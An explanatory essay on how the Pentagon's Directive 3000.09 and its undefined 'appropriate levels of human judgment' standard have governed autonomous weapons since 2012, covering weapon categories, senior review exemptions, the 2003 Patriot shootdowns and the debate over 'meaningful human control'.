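# How the Pentagon's flexible human-judgment standard shaped autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

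## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It governs how the armed services develop, test, buy and use weapons that can carry out some of the steps of finding, choosing and striking a target on their own. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post a decade later, approved the reissued version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. That version was still in force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for another update.

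The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to every weapon within the directive's scope, from a homing missile to a drone that finds its own targets. The January 2023 text has a glossary of 17 terms, including "operator" and "fielding", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment". Engineers and program managers have therefore had to design weapons without an official definition of the requirement's key word. Much of the rest of the directive is far more specific, including the rules on which weapons need approval from the department's top officials.

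Human judgment over the use of force means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It does not require manual control of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can assess the area, decide to launch, and leave the weapon to operate autonomously from then on. Public debate relies on informal labels that do not appear in the directive: a person "in the loop" chooses the targets, a person "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack, and a weapon with its human "out of the loop" operates without either kind of involvement. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defenses against drones said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement.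 Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, corrected him in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), noting that the 2012 directive had no such requirement. The January 2023 text has none either.

### What falls inside and outside the directive

The January 2023 text covers weapons from design through purchase and testing to use in the field, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies to force of any kind, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

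These exclusions cover mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters more as military staffs adopt AI. A program that sifts intelligence and proposes targets to a headquarters fires nothing, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it, even if it strongly shapes the eventual strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points to the war in Iran, where AI has been automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires, and finds it unclear where such tools belong in the Pentagon's categories. The directive gives little help, because its glossary refers the reader to the department's general military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

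### Three categories of weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

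A weapon's category therefore depends on who selects the target. The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself in the final stage of flight, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

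"Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, though they may lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is guiding them. In that case, the directive relies on tactics and procedure. The crew must time and aim the shot to make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are those the operator chose.

A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets. The glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". An operator who picks out the twelve tanks on a certain road has selected a target group, but if the operator orders a weapon to attack a certain make of tank wherever it finds one, the weapon selects the targets.

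Whether a weapon uses AI does not affect its category. Allen noted that the 2012 definitions, which the January 2023 text keeps almost word for word, do not include the term "machine learning". His example was the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that needs only ordinary software. In its autonomous mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. A missile that used the most advanced AI to navigate would not be autonomous in the directive's sense if a person had chosen its target. The January 2023 text does, however, set extra requirements for weapons with AI capabilities, which must conform to the department's ethical principles for AI and undergo testing of their own.

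The directive's definitions overlap because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone whose software can choose its own targets, but whose settings and orders forbid it to do so, fits both definitions. The approval provisions resolve the overlap by intent, exempting semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. Just Security draws the same conclusion from weapons already in service, arguing that technical capacity does not make a weapon autonomous unless someone decides to let it use that capacity.

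### What every weapon must satisfy

Some requirements apply to all covered weapons. The military services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The tests must provide enough confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intend, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's state, and switch its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and lawyers must review whether each weapon complies with the law of war.

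Several of these duties also contain terms that are open to interpretation. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

### The senior review

Certain autonomous weapons must also pass what the directive calls a senior review, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters operational use. Three top officials must approve the weapon each time, so any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

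| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that people need to exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow such judgment |
| Time and place | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
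| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the concept of use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
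| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and in use, and the controls are clear |
| AI, where present | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Officials review a weapon's design and a set of plans before development, then review evidence before fielding. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the first requirement on both lists, with no guidance on how much judgment is enough.

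A variant of an approved weapon needs a fresh review when its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive also explicitly requires a review when a modification gives an existing system autonomous functions, even after years of service, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*.

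The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time to react or that arrive in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
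- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

Both defensive exemptions also cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. No exemption therefore covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, even to defend a base. Semi-autonomous weapons have no such limit because an operator has chosen the target.

The services must submit any weapon that needs approval, so the organization that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether it is exempt. A working group of officials from across the department, which the January 2023 version of the directive created, advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that the department's acquisition guidance requires a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt,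 once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders in the field may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. A weapon that skips both reviews must still be designed for appropriate human judgment, because that requirement is in a separate paragraph that the waiver clause does not mention. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress must now be notified of any waiver.

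### How much can happen before the first gate

The development gate comes at the start of "formal development", well after work on a weapon has begun. For the largest programs, the directive ties the term to Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process. A program counts as one of the largest if, among other criteria, its expected cost exceeds $525 million for research, development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars.

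The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) describes the steps before that point. Officials first decide that the military needs new equipment and compare the options. At Milestone A they approve a phase to mature the technology and reduce risk, during which several competing companies normally demonstrate new technology in a relevant environment. Officials commit the money for full engineering work and formally initiate the program only at Milestone B, after a review of the preliminary design. A federal statute quoted in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* requires officials to provide, as far as practicable, for competitive prototypes "before Milestone B approval". For smaller programs, formal development begins after the equivalent preliminary design review.

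Experiments do not trigger the fielding review either, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A service can thus pay rival firms to build drones that choose their own targets, try them on a range and take them to an exercise before any of the senior officials has to approve anything. The human-judgment requirement still applies to design and testing from the start, but at that stage no one outside the program has to confirm that the program has met it.

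According to department guidance quoted by the Defense Acquisition University, successful prototypes are often left in the field for operators to use. The review required before fielding applies at that point, because the definition of fielding expressly includes prototyping efforts. Such a weapon may therefore face its first formal review when it already works and its users already want it.

### An open standard among fairly precise rules

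Legal scholars describe this mixture in terms of rules and standards. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's is decided afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. In Kaplow's (1997) water pollution example, from *General Characteristics of Rules*, a rule lists the substances that no one may release, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" ones and leaves a court to decide which those are. He treats the distinction as one of degree.

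"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is close to a pure standard. The directive does not specify how many seconds an operator needs to consider a target, or how large an area a weapon may search alone. The categories, the exemptions and the two gates are much more like rules, since a reader who knows what a weapon does and how its users mean to use it can usually tell whether it needs senior review. But "substantially differ" and "urgent military need" still leave room for interpretation, and Just Security notes that the directive does not fix how narrowly a specific target group must be defined.

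Kaplow's account helps explain the split. Rules are worth writing where the same conduct recurs often, and standards work better where cases vary so much that any particular one is rare. Missile defenses were already in wide use around the world, as Allen noted, and the directive covers them with a rule. The US government defends the general requirement's open wording by arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the domain of warfare and the circumstances.

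The comparison with ordinary law fails in one respect. Kaplow's analysis is mainly about courts that judge past conduct, and he says that it changes for advance approvals such as licenses. The senior review is an advance approval, in which three officials decide what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon before it reaches a battlefield. Exempt weapons skip this review, and the service that builds them mostly applies the standard to itself, through its own testing and training. The vagueness of "appropriate" therefore matters more for exempt weapons, which get less outside scrutiny.

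Kaplow describes precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule over time, because people can predict later decisions from earlier ones. The directive allows for something similar, since an approval also covers later versions of a weapon that do not differ substantially. But Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had tried to get a weapon through the review, so ten years after the directive was first issued, precedent had not made its standard more specific.

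### Three weapons in the flow chart

The January 2023 text includes a flow chart of four questions, none of them about human judgment, for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon goes into the ordinary purchasing process without that review if it meets any of these conditions: an earlier approval covers it or it will serve only as a semi-autonomous weapon; it defends crewed platforms or occupied bases against materiel under an operator's supervision; it defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way; or it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Any other weapon must be reviewed and may not go forward if it fails.

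The U.S. Navy describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles at close range, as able to search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess kills autonomously, against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. A new gun of this kind would be an autonomous weapon because no one picks the individual missile. It would still be exempt from the senior review if the crew could interrupt it, because it protects a crewed ship from materiel that arrives too fast for deliberation. The crew exercises its judgment earlier, in deciding when and where to switch the gun to automatic. The same gun on an uncrewed escort vessel would also be exempt, under the provision for defending uncrewed craft. The exemption would not cover using the gun to pick out and attack boats in an enemy harbor.

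The second weapon is an attack drone that a brigade sends against one formation of tanks. An operator sees the formation in reconnaissance footage, selects it and launches the drone. On its own, the drone flies out, recognizes the tanks, chooses the order in which to strike them, and dives. It is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because the operator chose a specific target group. According to Just Security, Ukraine used roughly this method in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone strike on airfields deep inside Russia, with operators selecting the targets on their screens and drones able to correct their course after losing the radio signal.

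This case is hard because targets can move before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance aircraft 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searched the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, Just Security thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete its engagement as intended to stop or seek further input from the operator. But the operator's intention may have been broad, and the directive sets no time or distance after which a scattered formation is no longer the group the operator selected. A program office that wants to stay in the exempt category could argue that the swarm is still attacking that group, while a cautious office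 has reason to build in an early cut-off.

If the same drone is instead ordered to search a valley and destroy any tank of a given model, it is autonomous. Under the glossary, a model of tank is not a specific target group, so the drone is selecting its own targets. It is not exempt, because it is not defending anything and its force is lethal and kinetic. Adding a live video feed and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. The drone must therefore pass both senior reviews unless an earlier approval covers it or the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. The program office could also change the software so that the drone, on finding a tank, sends back an image and waits for an operator to select the target. If that were the only mode intended for use, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would no longer need senior review.

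## How the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was written and explained

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" has been in the directive since its first version, which Ashton Carter signed on November 21, 2012. A Pentagon working group wrote that version. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, led the group, according to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his 2018 book *Army of None*. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is responsible for the directive and also had to review its guidance as technology and military needs changed.

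*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government working paper for talks at the United Nations, briefly describes the group's work. The group considered how the department had used autonomy in weapons, what it had learned, and how it might use autonomy in future. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted that advice in its notice of the new directive a week after Carter signed it.

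### What the 2012 text contains

The first page of the Department of Defense directive says its purposes are to set policy and assign responsibilities, and to minimize the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The glossary defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Possible causes of failure include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. A weapon that kills exactly the people its commander meant to kill has not failed in this sense, even if a machine selected them. The problem the drafters stated was therefore narrower than the moral question of whether machines should choose whom to kill at all.

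The judgment requirement opens the policy section of the 2012 text. Its sub-paragraphs cover testing and training, safeties and protection against tampering, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. This layout is the closest the text comes to explaining the phrase. It implies that a weapon allows appropriate judgment if it works as expected and its operator can see what it is doing. But nothing in the text makes those measures sufficient, and the officials who approved weapons had to check human judgment separately.

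The document also uses "appropriate" as an everyday word. Operators must use weapons with "appropriate care", engineers must build in "appropriate" safeties, and a clear interface helps people make "informed and appropriate decisions". Nothing in the text suggests that the word is more than standard official prose in the judgment requirement, though the drafters may have chosen it with great care.

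The approval system differed from today's in a few respects. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rather than the Vice Chairman, sat on the senior review with two under secretaries. The reviewers checked five items before formal development and six before fielding. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered only the defense of bases and vehicles with people in them. The Deputy Secretary could waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review. On May 8, 2017, four and a half years after issuing the directive, the department amended it, describing the changes as administrative updates to organizational titles and references. The amendment left the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," undefined.

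### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which use radar and ground-launched missiles to defend an area against air attack, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in two unintended engagements. The 2012 directive does not mention these incidents, but a 2018 United States working paper cites studies of them as a source of the lessons behind the directive's training requirements.

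Doubts about Patriot's automation went back a long way, as John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode does not fire until an operator authorizes it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's designers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

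That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. The Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on it, and he tried and failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

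The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, 2003, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what followed. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot computer matched its flight profile to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in accordance with their rules for self-defense, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

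The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of on those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. The Tornado's crew did not know that their identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power. The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

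After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush, so the first available launcher fired on its own. As the missile neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker switched on and found the F-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

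The two shootdowns killed three people and made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and almost certainly hit every one. But those nine missiles arrived amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and the board found that a largely automatic protocol, with operators who trusted the software, was poorly suited to those conditions. It also blamed the poor performance of the identification system and weak links between air defense units. It recommended giving Patriot's operators more involvement and control.

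An Army board of inquiry into the F-18 shootdown recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. In 2018 the United States took a position closer to the board's, writing that failures often result from operator error and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. Hawley also wants better training but doubts that it is enough. He argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

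The 2012 requirements fit these cases well. An operator who gets what the directive calls "traceable feedback on system status" should know whether a battery is in automatic mode, which the tactical director needed to know. The drafters may not have had the F-18 in mind when they wrote that line, but the working group did study the department's lessons from past use of autonomy, and Patriot was among the most prominent.

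### Why "judgment" and why "appropriate"

The United States explained its wording mainly in Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In the US opening statement of April 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Michael Meier said that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future lethal autonomous weapons. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", the phrase many other delegations were using, because the relationship between people and a weapon extends throughout its development and use, not just the moment of engaging a target. On this view, a crew that switches a Phalanx gun to automatic has already exercised judgment.

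In its 2018 paper, the United States developed the argument that an operator can have control over a weapon without using much judgment. It described an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button, by reflex, to approve whatever strikes the machine recommends. The United States also argued that automating routine tasks can give the operator more time to understand the situation. The paper's other example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds but gets the result he or she wanted.

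The button-pressing example is persuasive, and the Tornado crew came uncomfortably close to it. But it is a stronger objection to "control" alone than to "meaningful human control", because a campaigner could answer that control by reflex is not meaningful. The collision system shows that a machine can serve a person's intentions by taking over, but it doesn't select targets, so it is weak evidence about machines that do.

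The United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment varies with the setting and even between functions of the same weapon, some of which are better left to a computer. The paper gives Phalanx, the Aegis ship defense system and Patriot as examples of weapons for which less human involvement may be more appropriate.

Patriot is an awkward example because the same paper cites it as a source of accidents, but it illustrates the argument for flexibility, perhaps better than the United States intended. Automatic mode made sense against a ballistic missile that left no time for deliberation but was dangerous in skies full of friendly aircraft, so a fixed rule for Patriot would have been wrong in one setting or the other. The drawback of flexibility is that somebody has to choose the right level of human judgment for each setting, and after 1991 the Army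 chose badly despite Hawley's warning.

The United States also opposed setting international standards, arguing that technology might make them obsolete soon after governments agreed on them. Kaplow argues for standards when situations vary too much for rules, and the Pentagon's argument for its standard also covered situations that had not yet arisen.

Meier's statement came more than three years after Carter signed the directive, and the 2018 working paper came almost six years after. Both were arguments against a rival phrase, so the 2012 text is better evidence of what the drafters meant. It supports some of what the officials said. The working paper describes the directive as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting decisions, and the 2012 text does define such weapons and provide a way for them to be approved. The text is also consistent with the flexible reading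 of "appropriate", because it allows very different degrees of human involvement in different categories of weapon.

The sharp contrast between judgment and control is harder to find in the 2012 text. The original definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which CSIS reproduces, lets the weapon help with many tasks "provided that human control is retained over the decision to select" its targets. The drafters were evidently willing to write "human control" when they meant control over one particular decision. They used "judgment" for the requirement covering every weapon, including those that choose their own targets. A requirement of human control over target selection would have ruled those weapons out.

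In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre said that the directive lays out a process for reviewing weapons but does not answer the larger question of the department's policy on autonomy and human control. This is notable because he led the drafting, and the judgment requirement looks like an answer to that question. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that officers strongly believe a human should stay in the loop, though this is not official policy. In the same interview he said that people can act on very ambiguous guidance, such as permission to defend themselves coupled with an order not to start a war, but he was unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. He was talking about crises between nuclear powers, but an undefined standard is also supposed to rely on the good sense of the person who receives it.

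Scharre's public case for keeping people involved goes well beyond preventing unintended engagements. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk about his book *Army of None*, he described watching a girl of five or six scout his sniper team's position for the Taliban in Afghanistan. Under the law of war, he said, she was a combatant and his team could lawfully have shot her. None of them raised the idea. A machine programmed only to obey the law would have killed her. The story is a strong argument for human judgment because the soldiers' control of their weapons was never in question. What mattered was that they knew the difference between what was legal and what was right. However, the story is not evidence of what the working group discussed, and the 2012 text contains no ethical argument of this kind.

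### Whether "meaningful human control" is more exact

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organization, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gives this sequence and calls the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Two days was too short for the directive's wording to have been a reply to the report. The Pentagon, which wanted a way to review these weapons, had taken up the subject separately from its critics, who wanted to stop them.

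Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinizes weapons, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, so the drafters of the 2012 text could not have been rejecting it. The two phrases came to be opposed during the Geneva talks. By the third year of talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2016), which Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch prepared, set the US wording beside the campaign's demand for meaningful human control over the selection of targets and over every individual attack.

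Meier told the 2016 meeting that many delegations and experts found "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore difficult to understand, and that the United States shared this concern. The same objection applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin that disarmament campaigners published during the talks, noted that it was unclear how much judgment the United States would require for an individual attack. Just Security finds the two phrases equally ambiguous, and reports that in 2016 the US mission itself described its wording as deliberately vague.

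Supporters of meaningful human control have tried to specify what the phrase requires. In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, set out to break it into parts, drawing on work with the researcher Heather Roff. Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He adapted a scale of levels of control from research on how people supervise machines and paired it with a primer on the psychology of human reasoning. Such a scale is closer to a rule, because a government could pick a level and forbid anything below it. The Pentagon has published many requirements for testing and training, but no comparable scale for judgment.

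The two adjectives are about equally vague, but the campaign's version is more demanding because it requires people to control the choice of targets and each attack. The US phrase applies judgment to "the use of force", which can mean a single shot or a whole operation, and "levels" allows the amount of judgment to vary with no stated minimum.

The F-18 shootdown shows how the two standards differ. Nobody decided to attack anything, so the launch fails the campaign's test outright. Under the directive it would plainly be an unintended engagement, but the Army could still have argued that automatic mode was an appropriate level of human judgment against ballistic missiles and that the fault lay in the director's order. The Tornado shootdown is harder to judge under either standard, because a crew did decide to fire at one specific target. It is a matter of opinion whether a minute of thought,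 with a misleading symbol on the screen and poor communications, amounts to *meaningful* control or *appropriate* judgment.

The stricter phrase is hard to apply to defensive guns. A ship's crew that sets Phalanx to automatic does not control each interception, so anyone who wants to keep such weapons must either make an exception for them or treat the entire defense against a salvo as one attack. The United States avoided the problem in 2016 by insisting that the talks did not cover existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis.

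Some campaigners have come to treat the choice of words as secondary. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that virtually every state that spoke at that April's meeting stressed the need for human control, "be it meaningful or appropriate or necessary or significant". According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that year that states' references to control, judgment and intervention all expressed the same need. They are probably right about the general principle, but the agreement is of limited use to an engineer or a program manager, who has to know how much human involvement is enough.

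Hawley's experience suggests that requiring "control", the word campaigners prefer, accomplishes little by itself. For roughly 20 years, he writes, US air and missile defense systems operated under a mandate for "positive human control" that nobody ever clearly defined. Officials and developers confidently declared that they had met it, even when that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the control station. In his experience, the mandate had little effect on how the Army designed or used the systems. It is the closest US precedent for an undefined phrase about human involvement in weapons, and it worked poorly. Hawley considers it similar to the Pentagon's current policy on autonomy.

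Governments still disagree about the wording. Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while NATO's principles for the use of AI refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says several states in the Geneva talks pushed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. That phrase takes "judgment" and its flexibility from the American side and "control" from the campaigners. US representatives would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations and repeated the 2012 wording.

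## Three views of what the flexible wording did

The United States kept its wording, and people who have followed the directive closely disagree about the wording's effect inside the Pentagon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that rewrote the directive for 2023, and Paul Scharre, who led the drafting in 2012, think it gave the military a responsible way to build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and the physicist Mark Gubrud think it constrained very little. The White House and some defense analysts think caution and paperwork have kept useful weapons away from the troops who need them.

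Horowitz and Gubrud both say that the directive prohibits no weapon, and both have tried to correct people who think it is a ban. They disagree about whether a policy that bans nothing can still make weapons safer.

### The wording made responsible autonomy possible

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts with weapons that the US military already trusts, such as the Phalanx gun and homing missiles. The person who switches the gun to automatic or fires the missile has decided to use force and is accountable for the result. Horowitz takes appropriate human judgment to mean this kind of informed decision, made by an accountable person before force is used.

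He then applies the idea to weapons the military might build. One is an air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision in airspace where radio links do not work. A commander authorizes force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it after that. Horowitz sees little difference from today's radar-guided missiles except a smarter seeker. Another is a later version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In the present design a pilot decides on the use of force, but Horowitz imagines a version that has passed the Pentagon's tests and hunts enemy bombers by itself on a mission a commander has approved.

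An autonomous tank would be much harder to justify. He expects it to need close oversight and a narrow mission because it could meet so many kinds of target in such varied surroundings. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works better the "cleaner" the battlefield is. If a missile and a tank need such different amounts of human involvement, any single level that Pentagon officials wrote down would be too strict for the missile or too loose for the tank.

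The argument for the approval process is that something other than a published policy was already stopping autonomous weapons before 2012. Some of the best evidence comes from Gubrud, who opposes such weapons. In *US killer robot policy*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Noel Sharkey chairs, he recounts a 2003 meeting at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers assumed that robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants and did not expect ever to be able to approve an autonomous weapon. He also describes two Lockheed Martin projects of the mid-2000s, one for the Air Force and one for the Army, to build small missiles that would wander over an area and attack any tank, rocket launcher or radar they recognized. Both ended amid legal, ethical and technical questions.

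An unwritten barrier like this stops good weapons along with bad ones. Unlike a review with stated criteria, it also gives engineers no way to find out what they would have to show about a weapon. Horowitz adds that troops who might otherwise hesitate to use a weapon should trust it more if it has passed such a review.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, makes the same case on practical grounds. The 2012 text set up a review but did not say where to send a request, and nothing in the purchasing process made program offices ask whether they needed one. The 2023 text fixed both problems. Scharre also thinks the open standard now comes with a firm limit, because the 2023 text added a limit on area to the older one on time. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams without bounds.

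#### A standard that every example passes

The weak point is that none of Horowitz's imagined weapons would fail the standard for lack of human judgment. A commander would authorize each mission, including the tank's. The obstacle for the tank is the difficulty of testing it. If deciding to send a weapon out always counts as judgment, the human-judgment wording adds little to the separate requirement that the weapon work as its users expect.

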